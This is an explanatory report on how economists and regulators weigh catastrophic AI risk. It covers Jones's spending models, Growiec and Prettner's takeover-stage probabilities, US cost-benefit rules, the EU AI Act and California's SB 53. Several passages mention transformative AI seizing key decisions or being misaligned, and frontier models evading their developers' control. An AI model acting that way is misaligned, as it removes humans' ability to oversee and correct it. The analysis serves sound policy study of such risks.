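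More research may not settle the disagreement about the tail. In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus hardly disagree about the climate evidence. Both accept that civilization is very unlikely to collapse and that nobody knows how unlikely. They disagree about whether an outcome with such an uncertain probability belongs in the cost-benefit analysis, which is partly an ethical and practical choice. A regulator faces the same choice when deciding whether to include an AI loss-of-control scenario that some experts take seriously and others dismiss.

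Weitzman argues for including such outcomes because wrongly ignoring them would do more harm than wrongly including them. If a policymaker gives equal weight to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one, Weitzman thinks the policy should be closer to the one that would be best under the fat-tailed model, just as a homeowner who hears conflicting advice about fire insurance should not flip a coin. For example, if one model of an AI risk implies an expected loss of $1 billion a year and the other implies $100 billion, the average is $50.5 billion, which is about half the larger figure and 50 times the smaller one.

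This is sound when both models are credible, but the same arithmetic also gives great influence to models that are not. A third model with a weight of only 1 percent and an expected loss of $100 trillion would add $1 trillion to the average, so someone still has to decide which models deserve any weight. Strict rules may also have fat tails, as Weitzman recognizes when he asks about the dangers of nuclear power and of engineering the climate. If a ban on some AI research delayed a vaccine during a severe pandemic, the ban could be more dangerous than allowing the research. When the expected loss is infinite both with and without a policy, the theorem alone cannot show which is better.

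Weitzman recommends that economists keep using cost-benefit analysis but repeat it with many different assumptions about the extremes, trust the conclusions that hold throughout, and tell policymakers plainly when a conclusion does not. Some AI rules, such as the automated check on the hospital dosing tool, would pass this test easily. The check paid for itself by preventing ordinary errors, so counting a rare disaster that it might also prevent can only strengthen the case for it. The $100 million safeguard against an attack on the power grid would fail the test, because nearly all of its value depends on what the analyst assumes about the attack.

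## What do cost-benefit studies of catastrophic AI risk conclude?

Most cost-benefit studies of catastrophic AI risk conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing it than they do now. The recommended amounts range from about $1 billion a year to most of what humanity consumes. The studies differ mainly in how they value a life and in how much they assume spending would reduce the risk. The best-known estimate appears to leave out most of the cost.

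### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that value could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

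Spending may not remove the whole risk, so Jones models what it achieves. In a slightly rearranged form, the risk that remains after society has spent s years' worth of GDP is

p × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − e)^s]

where p is the risk with no spending, f is the share of it that money can remove, and e is the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, p is 1 percent and f and e are both one half. One year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5 percent. Society spreads the spending evenly over a period of danger, and at the end of that period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Future generations count for nothing.

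With these inputs and a ten-year period of danger, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. The last column of the table shows how this percentage changes when one input changes.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best yearly spending at other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5%, 23.2% at 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% at 20%, 20.8% at 80% |
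| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% at 20%, 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million, 20.2% at $15 million |
| Period of danger | 10 years | 5 to 20 years | 16.9% at 5 years, 10.2% at 20 years |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of the runs it was zero. Jones shows that this happens roughly when

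e × T × W < 1

where T is the period of danger in years and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline W is 0.6, so the left side is 3. If spending were five times less effective, or the removable share five times smaller, it would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". According to the article, 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones described $100 billion as "straightforward to justify".

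### A missing cost

The formula behind these results appears to count ten years of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption, although society pays for the spending every year. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP at his value of life.

Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The baseline recommendation falls to zero, and 15.8 percent of GDP becomes the right amount to spend on a 10 percent risk instead of a 1 percent risk. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In about 85 percent of the simulation runs, the best amount to spend would be zero, and the average across all runs would fall to roughly half a percent of GDP.

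Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only if the assumed risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected model recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. The case for large spending therefore depends on expert estimates of doubtful reliability, which Jones meant to avoid relying on by using a cautious baseline of 1 percent.

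The average spending across simulations is also not the best policy for someone who doesn't know the inputs, because each simulation is run as if they were known. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. In the corrected model, a planner who knew the true risk would spend nothing in the first case and 8.3 percent of GDP in the second, an average of about 4.2 percent. A planner who didn't know should act on the average risk of 2.55 percent and spend only about 0.8 percent of GDP.

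The forecasters with the highest estimates can therefore determine the result when a range of opinions replaces a single probability. If nine experts put the risk at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 20 percent, the average is 2.1 percent and optimal spending in the corrected model is zero. If the tenth expert says 40 percent instead, optimal spending is about 6 percent of GDP a year.

### Accepting risk in exchange for growth

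In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000. The left side increases as people get richer, so at some point society should stop. That point depends on η, the measure of risk aversion used in the dismal theorem.

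With η = 1, or logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable. The left side reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. With η = 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent, and with η = 3 the total risk is 2 percent. Jones's later slides summarize the risk for both η = 2 and η = 3 as 2 percent or less. Even with logarithmic utility, the answer is sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, which is below the left side's starting value of 6, so society should never start.

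Jones also considers a single risk taken at the moment society adopts AI and finds similar results. But if AI also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent with η = 2 and 26.5 percent with η = 3. It rises because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value as people get richer.

This comparison is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. If a ten-year delay halved a 20 percent risk of extinction, for example, most people alive today could still expect to benefit from the longer lives.

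### Benefits can have a heavy tail too

Suppose AI multiplies everyone's income by a factor M, and the chance that M exceeds x is 1/x. There is a 50% chance that incomes don't double. But the tail index is 1, so the average gain in money is infinite, and at any finite cost, AI would pass a cost-benefit analysis that only added up dollars.

Risk aversion greatly reduces the value of this tail. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth as much as a certain 2.7-fold increase in income, and with η = 2, as much as a certain doubling. Jones finds the same pattern in an extreme case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With logarithmic utility, any extinction risk short of certainty is then acceptable, but with η = 2 the acceptable risk is only 7.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when AI raises growth to 10 percent a year.

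Higher risk aversion thus makes extreme benefits count for less, while in Weitzman's theorem it makes extreme harms count for more. This is a reason to give more weight to catastrophes than to equally speculative riches, though a weaker one when the speculative benefit is a cure for cancer. An analyst who includes speculative AI disasters but leaves out speculative medical advances will make caution look better than it should.

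### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, divide the path to catastrophe into stages. Transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, may arrive (probability p₁) and take over the main decisions (p₂). It may be misaligned from the start (p₃), or it may start out aligned but later cause disaster because it cannot correct its goals (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

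p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

which is about 19 percent if each stage has a probability of one half. Growiec and Prettner present such numbers only as illustrations. They ask instead how large a risk of immediate extinction society should accept if the alternative is growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. The table sets their answers beside Jones's for a single risk, when AI does not lower death rates.

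| Risk aversion (η) | Jones: AI raises growth to 10% | Growiec and Prettner: AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | not calculated | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not calculated | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | not calculated |

With η = 2, the two answers differ by a factor of more than 4,000, mainly because the studies value a life differently. Jones chose his utility function to match the values of life that US agencies use. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at about a dollar a year.

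In their preferred case, with η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their conclusion that society should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on valuing life far more highly than is usual.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption society would give up to remove the risk. The same problem affects this result less because they use logarithmic utility, which here makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever. That sacrifice is easier to accept because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so people would start with an eighth of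 what they have now and return to today's level in about seven years. Few governments, however, could ask for it based on a growth forecast.

*The Economics of p(doom)* and Jones's papers assume that a misaligned AI would be a disaster for people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work ignores the incentives a misaligned superintelligence would have to help or harm humans. If the superintelligence had reasons to keep people alive, the probability of extinction would be lower than the probability of misalignment.

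### A smaller program

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject the argument that governments should act mainly for the sake of the vast number of people who might live in the future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

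In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley describe a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if only those people are counted.

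The estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak point, because it is a judgment about many measures together. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate separately how much risk that money would remove. But on their other assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe over the decade by only about 1 in 65,000.

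The pandemic measures have firmer support. One estimate puts the US cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. It would also apply to part of the danger from AI-designed viruses, but not to the danger of losing control of an AI system.

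### Is everyone's death worth the sum of individual deaths?

The value of a statistical life is based on small individual risks, such as those that workers accept for extra pay, and may not apply to extinction. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Jones notes that his earlier model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

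Actual spending suggests a lower value. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that $3 billion of US spending on asteroid deflection lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million suggested by Jones's model.

Low spending on asteroid defense may reflect how hard it is for voters to judge tiny probabilities. Chevalier doesn't conclude from it that people care less about extinction, and in a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans called asteroid defense a top priority for NASA. Countries may also spend little because they can benefit from each other's efforts without paying for them. She expects this free-riding to be a bigger problem for AI, because a country that limits AI development gives up income while its rivals may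 speed up.

A value of life estimated from small risks is most reliable when the total bill is small. Shulman and Thornley's program would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years, which people could realistically choose to pay. Jones's baseline would take 15.8 percent of everyone's income for a decade, and few studies of wages or safety equipment involve choices on that scale.

### What would the money buy?

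The studies disagree most about what safety spending can achieve. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by more than 20 times as much. If they are right, some measures are well worth funding even in the corrected version of Jones's model. The estimates may differ partly because Shulman and Thornley start with specific, cheap measures such as better laboratory safety, while Jones considers spending a large share of GDP on AI safety alone.

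A large budget might be hard to use. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. A budget of $310 billion a year would be about 6,000 times the 2020 spending, though the field has grown since. Training researchers and building laboratories take time, so the first years of such a program could achieve much less than the model assumes.

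Safety spending is also hard to separate from AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. A rule that delays a powerful model may cost the government little but greatly delay new medicines. Research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research while AI advances rapidly over 18 months. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent with a lower baseline risk. Gan describes these figures as results of an assumed scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. Gan also assumes how productive safety research is, so the model cannot show whether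 extra computing power would reduce the risk this much.

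## How do government rules for cost-benefit analysis treat catastrophes of unknown probability?

US rules for cost-benefit analysis let a federal agency describe a catastrophe without estimating its probability, but give little guidance on how to weigh that description against costs in dollars. A rule meant to prevent a rare AI disaster can therefore seem to have large costs and almost no benefits. The analysis also begins only when an agency proposes a rule, so agencies rarely have to justify doing nothing.

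### How US agencies justify a major rule

The main source of the requirement is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) explains, most agencies must ensure that the benefits of their rules justify the costs. For a rule with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, the process runs roughly as follows:

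1. The agency drafts the rule and estimates its costs and benefits.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the draft and can ask for changes.
3. The agency publishes the proposal, considers public comments and sends the final version back to OIRA.
4. Opponents can sue, and judges then examine the agency's analysis as part of the record.

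In 2025 the White House extended this review to independent agencies, which had been largely exempt. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains their new obligations.

OMB's instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* directed OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one. The 2003 version is in force as of late 2026.

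Under the 2003 version, agencies normally compare expected values, as if society were indifferent to risk. If scientists disagree too much for an agency to assign probabilities, the agency can present several plausible scenarios, along with any evidence about which is most likely, and consider more research before making a rule. Farber objects that OMB doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

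The 2023 version included guidance on people's aversion to risk, but its changes to discounting and to the treatment of harm abroad could have a larger effect on how agencies value catastrophes. The 2003 version sets a default discount rate of 7 percent, with 3 percent as an alternative. OMB's 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent, and the final text used 2 percent. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) suggests a default of about 3 percent, because the draft's 1.7 percent partly reflected years when central banks deliberately kept interest rates low.

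Preventing a $1 trillion disaster 50 years from now is worth about $34 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate and $372 billion at 2 percent. If the disaster is only five years away, the figures are $713 billion and $906 billion. The return to the 2003 version therefore matters much less for AI dangers that may arrive within a few years than for climate change.

Whether agencies count harm abroad affects the total no matter when the harm occurs. Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on effects on US residents and report other effects separately. If an AI-designed virus killed 10 million people spread evenly across the world's population, only about 400,000 of the deaths would count in the main total. The 2023 version gave agencies more room to include deaths abroad.

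British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury has revised many times. For a long time its discount rate was 3.5 percent, which Cordes breaks down into 1.5 percent for preferring benefits sooner and 2 percent for economic growth. Earlier editions attributed one percentage point of this rate to catastrophic risk, the chance that a disaster would wipe out a policy's benefits before they arrived. That point alone reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 38 percent. The UK thus quantified catastrophic risk, but used the figure to discount future benefits by a fixed rate, even when a policy might reduce that risk. The Treasury changed its approach to discounting in October 2026.

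### How catastrophic AI risk drops out

Effects without a dollar value are easy to overlook. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) reports that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or harm from a hostile AI system.

A tax case in Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* shows how much an omission can distort a cost-benefit analysis. In 2024, the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of the measures, its analysis listed only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs. It left out tax revenue because cost-benefit analysis treats taxes as a transfer from one party to another. AI disasters are left out because their probability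 is unknown, but the effect on the total is similar.

Agencies sometimes treat small probabilities as zero, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed this for some small and uncertain risks. This saves effort, but whether a risk looks tiny depends on the period considered. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) gives the example of an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of 1 in a million, which adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000 years. The relevant period for AI is much shorter, but a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 still adds up to about 3 percent over 30 years.

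Many AI risks never reach this stage because no agency proposes a rule. OIRA mostly reacts to agencies' proposals. Livermore argues that agencies choose their priorities under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups, and that costs and benefits have no formal role in the choice. The Environmental Protection Agency has taken the lead on greenhouse gases, but in 2022 no agency had a similar role for advanced AI.

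The courts add to this bias toward inaction. An agency that issues a rule may have to defend its evidence and reasoning in court, while people who sue an agency for failing to act almost never win. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the financial industry has long used cost-benefit analysis to slow, weaken and overturn rules. A company could similarly attack an AI rule if the estimate of the rule's main benefit came from a survey of expert opinion. But the demand for evidence also protects people from expensive rules based on guesses.

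The January 2025 order makes it harder to issue even rules with well-established benefits. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal and, as far as the law permits, offset the new costs with savings from those repeals. An AI rule that costs $2 billion a year would need $2 billion a year in savings from repeals, however large a disaster it prevented. The order exempts rules concerning national security and homeland security, and OMB's director can grant other exemptions, so some AI safeguards might escape these requirements.

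### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate a probability can instead calculate how large the probability would have to be. In the 2003 circular, OMB already recommends this method, called break-even analysis, for important benefits that an agency cannot quantify. An agency could therefore use it for an AI rule without waiting for reform. For a single type of disaster, the calculation is

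needed cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the disaster

A rule that costs $2 billion a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if it reduces the disaster's yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points. The last two columns show how high that probability must be without the rule, depending on how well the rule works.

| Loss from the disaster | Needed cut in yearly probability | Yearly risk needed if the rule halves it | Yearly risk needed if the rule removes a tenth |
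|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 percentage points | 4% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points | 0.4% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02 percentage points | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A regulator who believes the risk is 1 percent a year and that the rule would halve it should reject the rule if the loss is $100 billion and accept it if the loss is $1 trillion. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of severity as well as a rough idea of probability.

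The Delphi survey described earlier is too vague about severity to show whether the rule would break even. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the survey's five years is roughly 2.1 percent a year. If the loss were $100 billion, the survey's threshold for a financial catastrophe, the rule would have to remove nearly all of that risk to break even, compared with about a tenth if the loss were $1 trillion.

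When losses have a fat tail, the agency should use the average loss, which depends on the upper limit assumed for losses. Suppose disasters cost at least $100 billion and follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7. If losses are capped at $10 trillion, the average is about $1.1 trillion and the rule must cut the yearly probability of disaster by 0.18 percentage points. Raising the cap to $100 trillion more than doubles the average and lowers the needed cut to 0.08 percentage points.

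Ordinary benefits make the test easier to pass. If the same rule also prevented $1.5 billion a year in everyday fraud, reducing the risk of disaster would have to justify only the remaining $500 million of its annual cost. If the disaster would cause a $1 trillion loss, the rule would have to cut its annual probability by 0.05 percentage points.

Break-even analysis can't show whether a rule will achieve the needed cut. An agency that wants a particular answer can also choose a severity that produces it. Publishing the results for several severities, as in the table, makes this harder to hide and lets critics dispute a specific number.

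### Farber's scenarios

In 2022 the Institute for Law & AI published separate papers by Farber, Phillips-Robins and Livermore on how the US government should handle catastrophic risks.

Farber wants OMB to give agencies better methods for cases where they have no reliable probabilities. One is alpha-maxmin, a less pessimistic version of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The agency averages the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider, using a weight, alpha, that reflects how pessimistic it wants to be (this alpha is unrelated to the tail index).

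In Farber's example, one model implies an expected harm of $1 billion and another implies $10 billion. If these are yearly figures and a rule costing $2 billion a year would halve the harm, the rule is worth adopting when the pessimistic model gets more than a third of the weight. Farber defends the method because politicians and the public can understand this choice of weight, whereas a technical model may hide it.

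Nobody can check whether one third is the right weight, so two officials with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions. Deciding which worst case is plausible enough to include also requires at least a rough judgment of probability.

Farber also discusses robust decision making, a method from the research organization RAND. Analysts use a computer to test policies under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which each policy fails, and then redesign the policy. This could help an agency find a safeguard that works reasonably well in many situations. But analysts need a model of how the harm happens, and there is no generally accepted model for a loss of control over AI. Farber acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a single best method and that many agencies are already overburdened.

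Farber proposes borrowing from federal guidelines for environmental impact statements to organize the discussion of uncertainty. Those guidelines required agencies to identify missing information, summarize the credible evidence and consider catastrophic outcomes, even unlikely ones, as long as the analysis was not pure conjecture. Farber chose this model partly because agencies and courts knew it well. That advantage is smaller now because the White House's environmental council withdrew its regulations in 2025.

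### Phillips-Robins's written justification

Phillips-Robins argues that the analysis should keep probabilities at its center because every policy choice is an implicit bet. Under this proposal, OMB would tell agencies to estimate costs and benefits as well as they can, pay attention to fat tails, and also explain in words why the policy makes sense. Each relevant agency would also send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the catastrophic risks in its field and proposals for reducing them.

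The written explanation is meant to prevent what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the cost of human extinction at at least $600 trillion. At that value, the benefits of a $2 billion rule would equal its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 300,000, a change nobody could measure. By similar reasoning, a government might have banned particle accelerators because a few scientists suggested that one could destroy the Earth.

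Phillips-Robins replies that a very large claimed benefit is itself a reason for suspicion. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives more often reflects a mistake in the analysis than a claim that it will save ten. A convincing explanation of how a safeguard would prevent AI-assisted attacks on the power grid might describe how an attacker would use the AI system and which step the safeguard would block.

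However, it is unclear how good an explanation has to be to override the numbers. A vivid explanation could get a bad rule approved, and an official who dislikes a good rule could always call its explanation weak. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle partly because intuition is prone to bias, but judging these explanations would also depend on intuition.

Better guidance might also have little effect on what agencies do. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025), many agency analyses fail to meet the circular's requirements, and neither version is likely to fix this. The economist Kenkel argues that the 2003 version has helped agencies write good rules without excessive costs. This is a reason to be careful about changing it, but a good record with ordinary rules is weak evidence of how well it would handle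 an unprecedented disaster.

### Livermore's separate review

Livermore thinks the main problem is the process, not the method. Under his proposal, the president would order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, which OIRA would lead with help from other agencies and public comments. Reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including research funding and new laws as well as regulations. They would first work through the backlog of neglected risks and then update their findings regularly.

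There are precedents for giving OIRA a more active role. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" requesting action, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to move forward with trans-fat labels. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and identified several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

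For AI, this proposal addresses the first obstacle, since better methods don't help if no agency uses them. But Livermore admits that the earlier efforts may have diverted agencies from more valuable work. OIRA was already badly stretched in 2022, so Livermore would ask Congress for more money and staff.

The precedents are also easier cases. Researchers could study how many people trans fats harmed, but reviewers of AI risks would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. If the reviewers found a worthwhile measure, an agency or Congress would still have to adopt it. The review would also depend on the president's support, and since January 2025 the White House has directed agencies and OMB to reduce the total cost of regulation.

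## Where do risk-based AI laws and company thresholds miss rare, large harms?

Risk-based AI laws are weakest against harms that arise across many uses of AI or strike many organizations at once. Some also set a single damage threshold and treat every disaster above it alike. Unlike the US rules for cost-benefit analysis, these laws don't require regulators to show that each safeguard is worth its cost, so regulators can act even when the probability of harm is unknown. But lawmakers and companies still have to decide which systems are dangerous. They usually judge by a system's intended use, computing power or abilities, which are only rough guides to how bad the worst outcome could be.

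### The EU AI Act and intended use

In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the part of the EU's AI Act that contains its definitions, risk means the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act does not make anyone calculate that combination for each product. It sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few uses outright, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk in either of these cases:

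- It is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product.
- Its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

The hospital dosing tool would probably be high-risk as a medical device, but the airline's refund chatbot would not be. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the many uses with few or no duties.

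This works well for harms that belong to a single use. But the dosing tool and the refund chatbot may run on the same model, and that model's ability to help design a virus is not part of either product's purpose. The Act recognizes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, but classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

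Grading systems one at a time also hides correlated losses. In the earlier example of 10,000 companies, each company's system would get the same grade whether the failures were independent or all happened at once.

Companies may also split up or relabel systems to avoid strict tiers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* predicts this but gives no cases. The Act does leave some room for it. A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, though the provider must document the decision and register the system. A failure in a narrow task can still cause widespread harm if thousands of organizations rely on the same tool for it.

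### The EU's tier for powerful models

The EU partly filled this gap with a separate tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market (for example, by harming public health or security), and can spread at scale to products built on those models.

*Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as how many users they have and what tools they can access. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

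Counting users is a sensible way to look for correlated loss. Kolt and colleagues object that the definition of systemic risk covers only "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects and so largely leaves out unpredictable cascades. Their objection is a little harsh, since the definition also refers to risks that spread at scale. But each developer is responsible only for its own models, so nobody has to estimate what would happen if several companies' models failed together.

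Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with these duties. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company sets measurable risk tiers in advance and decides which of them are acceptable.
2. Before a release, it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words.
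3. It compares the estimates with the tiers. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, explains that the company must leave a safety margin in case its tests were incomplete or people get around its safeguards.
4. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office, and releases the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.
5. It reports serious incidents after release. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

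CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk. Setting that level in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release, but the company can still choose a lax level at the start. The Code also sets no limit on the combined risk from all companies.

### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The EU's stated reasons include late technical standards and higher-than-expected compliance costs.

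Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt from them until their makers significantly change the design. According to a recital in the Omnibus, software meant solely for efficiency or automation does not perform a safety function. But software that only makes power grids more efficient could cause a huge blackout if it failed at every grid operator at once.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk, which have applied since August 2025. The delay therefore affects everyday harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, more than it affects misuse of frontier models. But it also leaves less protection against some large accidents, such as the faulty update that sends the same wrong dose to every hospital, which would fall mainly under the postponed rules.

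### California and New York

California's SB 53 approaches AI risk by the size of the potential harm rather than by how the system is used. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the nation.

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's official name, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

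- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

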